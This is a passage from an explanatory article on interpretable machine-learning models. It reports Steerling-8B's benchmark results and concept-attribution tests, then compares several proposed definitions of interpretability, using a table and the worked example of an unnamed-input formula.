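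The loss of ability was moderate. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, all having used at least twice as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45%. In smaller experiments, all four of the researchers' measures of interpretability improved when the researchers used more computing power.

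*The Standard Interpretable Model* includes an outside test of Steerling-8B that measured how many labelled concepts are needed to account for the ways the model's internal state can change just before it chooses a word. About 500, or 1.5% of the labelled concepts, accounted for nearly all of these changes, though that is still too many for a person to inspect, according to the paper. Allowing only 16 concepts made the dependence exact but the predictions worse. The result is encouraging, but it does not mean that those 500 concepts supply most of each word's score. All the concept values come from the same internal state, and enough different measurements of that state will determine it, whatever their labels.

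### Whether a universal definition is possible

Barbiero and colleagues report a claim by Murphy (2023) that no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. They offer their own mathematical definition in reply. It is universal in the sense that it covers every function and every user, but someone has to specify the user and the translation before applying it.

The other proposals also leave details unspecified, and whether a model counts as interpretable depends on how people fill them in. The formula 2 + 0.5x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 3x₃, whose inputs have no names, is a good test case.

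| Proposal | What someone has to choose | Verdict on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | the constraints | passes if the constraint is a limit of five weights, fails if it is named inputs |
| *Foundations of Interpretable Models* | the user and the translation | passes for anyone who can do the arithmetic |
| *The Standard Interpretable Model* | the user's vocabulary and limits | fails if the user has no word for the inputs |
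| Merry and colleagues | the audience and the purpose | passes for someone checking the arithmetic, fails for a doctor who wants to know what drives the risk |
| Madsen and colleagues | the attributions, alterations, descriptions, tolerance and coverage | fails, because the inputs have no descriptions |

The disagreement follows the old distinction between simulatability and decomposability. The definition based on two routes accepts the formula because a person can work it out, while the definitions that require shared concepts or accurate descriptions reject it because its parts have no meaning. So far the evidence supports Murphy. "Never" is harder to defend, since the failure of five proposals does not prove that a sixth must fail. Murphy's claim is most plausible if "universal" means that a definition must give one verdict per model, regardless of who is asking. A formula with unnamed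 inputs is enough for one person's purpose and useless for another's, and a definition would be worse if it hid this difference.

A definition can depend on its audience and still be precise. Whether a text is readable depends on the languages the reader knows, but once we name the reader, we can find out by asking them to read it. Merry and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce stage fright by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist checks the trials behind that statement.

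The danger is that the model's maker also chooses the audience. A company could name its own engineers as the audience, show that they understand a credit model, and then tell an applicant who cannot follow the model that it is interpretable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* holds that once the premises are fixed, analysis or measurement can settle whether a model meets them, without a user study. That is true of a condition such as "the output is a weighted sum of at most seven concepts", but finding out whether seven is the right number for loan applicants takes experiments with them.
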